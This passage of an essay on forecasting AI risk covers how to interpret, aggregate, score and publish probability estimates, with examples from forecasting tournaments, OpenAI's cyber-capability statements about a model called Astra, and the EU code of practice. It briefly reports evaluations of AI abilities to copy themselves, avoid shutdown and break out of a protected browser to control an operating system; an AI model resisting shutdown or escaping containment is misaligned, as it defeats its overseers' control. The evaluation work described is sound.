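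They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. This may be a fair rule for a political argument, but someone trying to be accurate has to consider errors in both directions.

### Should anyone else accept it?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to the authority people give these estimates. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take the estimate seriously without seeing their evidence. They think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record.

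Asteroid experts have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No similar data exist for AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide very little evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it.

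Estimates varied widely in the 2022 tournament, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave a figure close to zero.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which of two disagreeing forecasters is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, which can be anything from 0 to 100%, but one reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast different events, they would need to make roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of scoring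 better.

These figures are much too pessimistic for forecasters who answer the same questions, because most of the luck then cancels out. About 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, and only the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1% would make a difference. But nobody has a record of even 1,000 resolved questions about rare AI disasters, and a shorter record tends to favor forecasters who underestimate the risk.

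Alexander's best argument for taking such numbers seriously uses the example of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they give a US president a 17% chance of impeachment, that number has properties that 38% lacks. About 17% of the events they rate at 17% happen, other good forecasters reach similar figures, and an oil trader who used the team's numbers would make more money over time than one who guessed. Alexander therefore sees no reason not to call 17% the chance of impeachment.

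This is convincing for impeachments, but good forecasters don't converge on Alexander's own 20% probability that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, and nobody can check its calibration or profit from it. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly.

He also compares quoting an AI researcher's estimate with quoting climatologists on global warming. Neither quote is an argument, but the listener learns from either that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because climatologists largely agree about whether the world is warming. When experts' estimates range from 0.25% to 12%, a single estimate is a good reason to read that expert's arguments but not to adopt the number.

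How we interpret probability matters most when a forecaster has to justify her number to a government. If the forecast only states what she believes, the government needs some reason to share that belief, such as her record on similar questions. But she can also treat the forecast as a claim about what the information supports, then lay out that information and let others check whether it leads to her number. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to do this, and they praise the 2022 tournament for publishing participants' reasoning.

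### What should a government do with it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't justify limiting people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also worry about multiplying a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. If a catastrophe would kill billions of people, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development.

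The multiplication can at least show when the disagreement matters. In an invented example, an official is considering a restriction that costs $500 billion and would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe, p, by a quarter. She values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if

p × ¼ × $100 trillion > $500 billion,

which means if p is above 2%. The median AI expert's 3% is in favor of the restriction and the median superforecaster's 0.38% is against it. A measure with the same effect that cost only $10 billion would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.04%, so both groups' medians support it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this second type, which make sense across a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

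An official who won't put a number on the probability still has to accept or reject the $500 billion restriction. Rejecting it while accepting the other figures means acting as if the probability were below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, which seems a fair objection.

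The example also depends heavily on the assumption that the restriction would cut the risk by a quarter. An estimate of the overall risk doesn't show how much the restriction would reduce it, so even a perfectly accurate estimate would not be enough to choose a policy.

Harford makes a similar point about forecasts in general, using the example of a mainframe computer company that carefully predicted world demand for computing power. Its figures might have been accurate, but it hadn't seriously considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. He suspects that swapping estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI kills everyone, may be a way of avoiding serious conversations about regulation. He also thinks these estimates draw attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

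His complaint is about how people use the numbers, and Alexander's essay, which appeared well before the column, doesn't answer it. A clear and coherent 10% can still be useless to someone choosing between stricter isolation of AI agents and better defenses against fraud. Sempere considers forecasts more valuable when somebody commissions them for a particular decision, and finds that most questions about AI aren't tied to a decision.

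Probabilities are best suited to decisions that come up repeatedly. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) shows that if a finite set of predictions meets a certain standard of calibration, a decision-maker can anticipate the range of results that a policy will produce. An agency that inspects hundreds of AI products a year could use forecasts in this way. Nobody can do this with extinction, because it can happen only once. Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller losses of money or life from AI, since people can observe those and may learn something about the larger risks.

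## What to publish alongside a probability

An official who reads that a serious AI incident has a 10% chance this year needs to know what counts as serious, who will decide, and when the forecaster made the forecast. If it dates from January and she reads it in July after six months without a serious incident, the chance for the rest of the year is only about 5%, assuming a constant rate. She also needs the date to tell whether the forecaster could have known about recent events, such as the break-in Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026.

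A reader also needs to know what information the forecaster used and what probability he started from, especially if she is combining his forecast with other people's.

### Two forecasts of 17%

Suppose Fay and George both start with a 5% probability of an incident. Fay learns of one broken safeguard and George of another. The two findings are independent, and each has a likelihood ratio of 4, so both forecasters report 17.4%. Their average forecast is also 17.4%, but someone who knew both findings would put the probability at 45.7% (odds of 16 to 19).

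To recover this from the reports, a reader has to know the prior. If n people share a prior and hold independent evidence, then

combined odds = (product of their reported odds) / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

The division removes the extra copies of the prior, which every report contains. The same two reports of 17.4% can support very different conclusions:

| Shared prior | Likelihood ratio of each person's evidence | Probability on all the evidence |
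|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 45.7% |
| 17.4% | 1 | 17.4% |
| 40% | 0.32 | 6.2% |

In the last row, Fay and George have each found some reason to be less worried, and together they should be much less worried than either is alone.

### Averaging log odds and pushing averages outward

Some people average log odds instead of probabilities. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, while the average of their log odds corresponds to 9.1%. An advantage of averaging log odds is that when both forecasters see the same new evidence, they get the same result whether they update before or after averaging. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, that result is 28.7%. With ordinary averages, updating first gives 41.9% and averaging first gives 57.8%. A drawback of averaging log odds is that a single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other forecasts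 are.

Fay and George have the same log odds, so averaging them doesn't help. A common remedy is to multiply the average log odds by a number greater than 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. Researchers in geopolitical forecasting tournaments found that this often made group forecasts more accurate. But doubling Fay and George's average log odds moves their forecast from 17.4% to 4.2%, which is further from the right answer.

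The push went in the wrong direction because it started from 50%. For a rare event, it should start from the shared prior. The prior has log odds of −2.94 and the average report has −1.56, a difference of 1.39. Adding twice that difference to the prior gives log odds of −0.17, or a probability of 45.7%.

Even this version fails if the evidence overlaps. If Fay and George had read about the same broken safeguard, the right answer would be 17.4%, and the push would count one finding twice. If ten people had read about it, treating their evidence as independent would give 99.998%.

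Plain averaging can mislead too. Suppose that Fay and George read the same finding, and Hana learns from another team that a different safeguard has become much stronger. Her evidence has a likelihood ratio of ¼, so she reports 1.3%. The two findings cancel out, so all the evidence together supports the prior of 5%. Averaging the three log odds gives 7.7%, because the finding that two people read gets twice the weight of Hana's. Tripling that average's distance from the prior in log odds gives 17.4%, the same probability as without Hana's evidence.

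People who forecast AI incidents read many of the same company disclosures, so their evidence probably overlaps a lot. A reader can't correct for this without knowing what each person read. If all forecasters list their findings with a likelihood ratio for each, the reader can cross out the duplicates. For example, if Fay and George each list two findings with a ratio of 2 and share one of them, there are three separate findings. Their combined ratio is 8, which raises a starting probability of 5% to 29.6%.

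### Saying how far the number would move

The forecaster who was undecided between yearly chances of 1% and 20% can show how much new evidence could change her estimate by listing the evidence she is waiting for and the probability she would give after each possible result.

In the earlier safeguard example, the forecaster gave an 11.5% chance to a finding that would raise her estimate from 5% to 17.4%, and an 88.5% chance to one that would lower it to 3.4%. The expected size of the change, up or down, was just under three percentage points. She could have published that figure beforehand as a simple measure of her estimate's resilience.

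Readers can check over many questions whether a forecaster changes her probabilities as much as she should. A coherent forecaster can't predict the direction of her next change, so the variances of her changes add up. If she starts at p, the squares of all her changes until the question resolves, including the last jump to 0 or 1, should total p(1 − p) on average, or 0.09 if she starts at 10%. If her totals are regularly higher, she is probably overreacting to news, and if they are regularly lower, probably underreacting. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed this into a test in 2021.

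### The case for a range

Many forecasters publish a range, such as 5% to 20%, instead of a single probability. A reader may not know whether the range shows where the forecast could be next month, how much estimates from several models differ, or which starting assumptions the forecaster considers reasonable.

Some philosophers and statisticians think a belief can itself be a range of probabilities. They argue that the evidence about AI incidents is too thin to favor 10% over 12%, so a person who reports exactly 10% is claiming to know more than she does. An imprecise probability represents her belief by the set of probabilities she can't rule out. De Finetti's single fair price then becomes a buying price and a selling price. With a range of 5% to 20%, she would pay up to $5 for a ticket worth $100 if an incident happens, and would sell one for $20 or more, but would refuse to trade at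 prices in between.

A range of probabilities seems a more honest description of how most people feel about such events than a single number, but it causes trouble when they learn something. If a finding has a likelihood ratio of 4, a range of 5% to 20% becomes 17.4% to 50%, which more than doubles its width. Its width in log odds stays the same, and no later finding can narrow it on that scale if the likelihood ratio is the same at both ends. Someone who starts with a range of every probability between 0 and 1 will still have that range after any number of such findings. Ranges for an unknown yearly rate can narrow, because a long record of incidents brings estimates from different priors closer together.

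The philosopher Adam Elga raised another objection in 2010. Suppose a person's range for an incident is 30% to 70%. She is offered a bet that loses $10 if the incident happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. The first is worth taking only if the probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. With her range, she may refuse both, although taking both would earn her $5 for certain. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that she should plan for both bets together, but she can do that only if she knows the second is coming.

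For a yes-or-no event, giving a single probability and saying what would change it seems more useful than giving only a range. An official who would act above 10% can't tell from "5% to 20%" whether to act. A range is still worth adding if the forecaster explains which assumption leads to each end.

### Can anyone score a range?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, 2012) showed that no rule whose score is a single real number can do the same for ranges of probabilities.

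Suppose a cautious forecaster has a range of 5% to 20% and judges every possible report by its worst expected penalty within that range. If she reports 20% under the Brier rule, her expected penalty is 0.07 if the probability is 5% and 0.16 if it is 20%, so her worst case is 0.16. For her to prefer reporting the range, the rule would have to give the range an expected penalty below 0.16 at both ends. But then a person who believes the probability is exactly 20% would also get a better expected score by reporting the range, so the rule has to encourage one of them to misreport.

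Seidenfeld and his colleagues avoided this by using scores with more than one part, where the later part matters only when the first is tied. Such scores are awkward for a tournament that has to rank or pay people.

The 2025 paper on truthful elicitation by Singh, Chau and Muandet instead has the decision-maker first tell the forecaster the method for turning a range into a single number. The forecaster applies that method to her own range, which leaves her with one probability to report honestly. A single method would reveal only one number from the range, so the decision-maker chooses among several at random. In a simple version, a coin toss decides whether the low end or the high end counts, and the Brier rule scores that end. A forecaster whose range is 5% to 20%, and who follows the chosen method, does best by reporting 5% as the low end and 20% as the high end.

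The guarantee of honesty holds only if the forecaster uses the decision-maker's method to evaluate her own score. Someone who always worries about the worst case might not do this.

### Building a conditional tree

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding the evidence that would change a forecaster's mind. The researchers tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

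Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After giving a probability of extinction, each person named events that would change it substantially and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 or 2070. For each event, the interviewer asked how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise criteria, because a phrase like "major progress" is too vague to determine whether a forecast came true.

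The numbers in such a tree constrain each other. If C is the earlier event and U the final outcome, then

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(U | C) × P(C)] / [1 − P(C)].

The result can't be negative, so an event with a 10% chance can't make the outcome more than ten times as likely. The survey checked answers against this limit and asked people to revise any that broke it.

One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs. The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, and they thought such an event would make extinction 1.9 times as likely, raising their estimate to about 32%. The superforecasters started at 0.25% and thought it would make extinction 13.4 times as likely, raising their estimate to about 3.4%. The superforecasters would therefore treat the event as much stronger evidence than the experts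 would, but their estimate would still be far below the experts' starting estimate.

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues estimated how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction answering each one would remove on average. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probability and the old one for each possible answer, weighted it by the chance of that answer, and added the results. They compared this total with what the person would learn from being told the final outcome. By the same measure, the safeguard test in the earlier example removes about 7% of the forecaster's uncertainty about an incident.

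The best question from the interviews, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best of the popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold removed 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

Only eight superforecasters took part in this comparison, so one person's strong opinion could change a question's rank. The scores also depend on people's guesses about how they would react to events that haven't happened, and their actual reactions may differ.

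Large trees quickly become impractical. When the researchers combined four questions, they had to ask about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers, and ten questions would have required 1,024. Publishing the two or three most informative conditional forecasts is more realistic.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute used similar questions to study why people disagree about AI risk. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 11 who were skeptical. All the worried participants were experts in the field, while nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the worried group spent a median of 31 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the skeptics spent a median of 80.

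The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, because each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair's forecasts, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

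Suppose two people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is but agree that a test has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous ability. Neither expects their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so neither can expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink on average. A crux like this test can bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each result is.

For example, suppose a worried person whose forecast is 20% gives a crux a 60% chance of happening, and would move to 28% if it did and 8% if it didn't. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.12% gives the crux a 10% chance and would stay below 1% either way. The skeptic expects the gap between them to shrink from about 20 points to about 10 on average, while the worried person expects it to stay above 19. Both can agree in advance that the crux is worth watching, although each thinks the result is more likely to favor their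 own view.

Much of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. Their median forecasts of severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics. A reader who saw only the figures for 2100 would miss this, which is a good reason to publish forecasts for more than one deadline.

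### A conditional probability is not a causal effect

McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in their trees to cause or prevent extinction. An event can be a useful warning sign without being a cause, as smoke is of fire, but an official who wants to know what a decision would achieve needs to know which events are causes.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from politics. If the Democrats win an election, the economy may be more likely to do badly the next year, because voters often turn against the party in power when the economy is already weak. That forecast could be accurate without being a reason to vote against the Democrats.

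AI companies' pauses create the same difficulty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company will probably notice, so it has an 80% chance of pausing development if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. Whether the model is dangerous or not, a pause halves the risk of an incident:

| | Chance of an incident with a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
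| Dangerous model | 15% | 30% |
| Safe model | 1% | 2% |
| Conditional forecast | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Effect of imposing the choice | 3.8% | 7.6% |

The third row gives the probability of an incident if we see the company pause. Two-thirds of the pauses involve dangerous models, so a pause is evidence that the model is dangerous. The fourth row gives the probability if someone outside the company ordered the pause without knowing which kind of model the company had. An official who used the third row to set policy would conclude that pauses triple the risk.

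A forecaster who gives one probability for a release on schedule and another for a delay should therefore say which kind she means. She can also account for common causes by giving separate probabilities for dangerous and safe models, as in the first two rows. Alexander reports that people at the Forecasting Research Institute think this task suits AI forecasters, which could work through a thousand combinations of ten variables with little effort. This approach would still fail if nobody thought to include the variable that mattered.

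He says that about a year before his November 2026 article, the institute tested AI models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. This shows the decision's true effect, which nobody can observe directly in the real world. It is unclear how well the results will carry over to forecasts about AI companies.

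### A forecast of other people's answers

The expert panel LEAP shows how easily a reader can lose track of what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had instead asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios as the best match at the end of 2030.

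The answer to that question doesn't reveal what a panelist believes about AI. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 77% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 17% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.1 × 77% + 0.9 × 17%, or 23%. Another panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 72% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. His expected share is also 23%, although he thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as she does.

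The institute sensibly worded the question so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. After the criticism, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Some panelists may also have misread the question, and correcting the report doesn't fix their answers. The institute could have asked panelists for both their own probability and the expected vote, then interpreted the first and scored the second.

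### What "cannot rule out" tells a reader

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI defines a model's cyber capabilities as critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

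By Cromwell's rule, nobody should completely rule out any factual claim. OpenAI could therefore have said it couldn't rule out that a much weaker model met the definition, even if the chance was one in a million. In practice, the phrase clearly meant more than that, because OpenAI had assessed its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. But the phrase would fit a probability of 2% or 60%.

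OpenAI's actions give a better idea of what it meant. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent for risky actions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. The phrase therefore seems to mark the point where OpenAI thought it should start taking precautions.

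Precautions can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. If they cost $100 million and would prevent a loss of $5 billion, they are worthwhile at any probability of that loss above 2%. If a company publishes this threshold and its own probability estimate, readers can see whether it acted because the danger was likely or because the precautions were cheap.

OpenAI's language then became stronger. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI believed that it did. OpenAI had found that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by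 experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

This is useful evidence, but without probabilities a reader can't tell how much it changed OpenAI's estimate. Suppose the company was 90% sure by September. If it had been 20% sure on August 7, the new evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of 36, and if it had been 2% sure, the ratio was 441. The September conclusion also doesn't show that the August statement was well judged, since "cannot rule out" would have been just as true if Astra had failed every later test.

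### What the EU's code asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to companies whose models could pose large-scale risks. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each such risk. The code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, as well as ranges of percentages and of damage in euros.

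It asks for more detail about future capabilities. Companies sort risks into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Two other requirements nearly cover resilience and a track record. A company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering a risk acceptable would no longer hold. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in its assessment, and the code mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as one thing to consider.

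These are good requirements, but a company that writes "unlikely" can satisfy the rule on risk estimates without giving the EU's AI Office a forecast that anyone could score. One company could also use the word for a probability of 1% and another for 20%. Adding a number and a prior to the explanation that the code already requires would take little extra work.

### A specimen report

This report is about an invented country, Norland, whose public hospitals use AI agents to schedule appointments. The numbers are also invented.

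| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agents wrongly cancel at least 1,000 appointments within 24 hours. |
| Deadline | The cancellations happen in 2027, and the hospital regulator confirms them in writing by March 31, 2028. |
| Forecast | 22%, made on December 1, 2026. There is a further 3% chance that the event happens but the regulator doesn't confirm it. |
| Prior | 10%. Ordinary scheduling software caused such an event in one of the past 18 years, and Laplace's rule gives 2/20. |
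| Evidence | An October audit found that agents can cancel appointments in bulk without approval (likelihood ratio 3). Some hospitals have since limited daily cancellations (ratio 0.75). The odds go from 1:9 to 1:4, or 20%. |
| Information used | The audit report and the hospitals' notices about the limits. News stories about the audit count for nothing extra. The forecaster has not seen the hospitals' own logs. |
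| Model error | There is a 10% chance that this method is badly wrong, in which case the event has a 40% chance: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%. |
| Resilience | Independent testers report on December 15. They have a 60% chance of finding that bulk cancellation still works if the event is coming, and 30% if it isn't. That finding would raise the forecast to 36%, and its absence would lower it to 14%. The expected change is 10 percentage points. |
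| Passing time | If nothing has happened by June 30, 2027, the chance for the rest of the year is about 12% at a constant rate. |
| Range | 14% to 30%. The ends come from priors of 5% and 15%, with everything else unchanged. |
| Effect of a decision | 8% if the health ministry requires human approval for cancellations from January 1, and 24% if it doesn't. These are estimates of what the rule would cause. The ministry has a 10% chance of adopting it and will decide on cost alone, so the conditional forecasts are about the same. |
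| Threshold for action | The ministry considers backup staff worth paying for above 15%. The forecast supports hiring them, but a good result on December 15 would reverse that. |
| Track record | The forecaster's last 60 forecasts of software failures have a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for always giving the base rate. Of 15 events with forecasts between 15% and 25%, four happened. |
| Interests | The forecaster has no financial ties to the hospitals or the company that makes the agents. |
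| Next update | December 16, 2026. |
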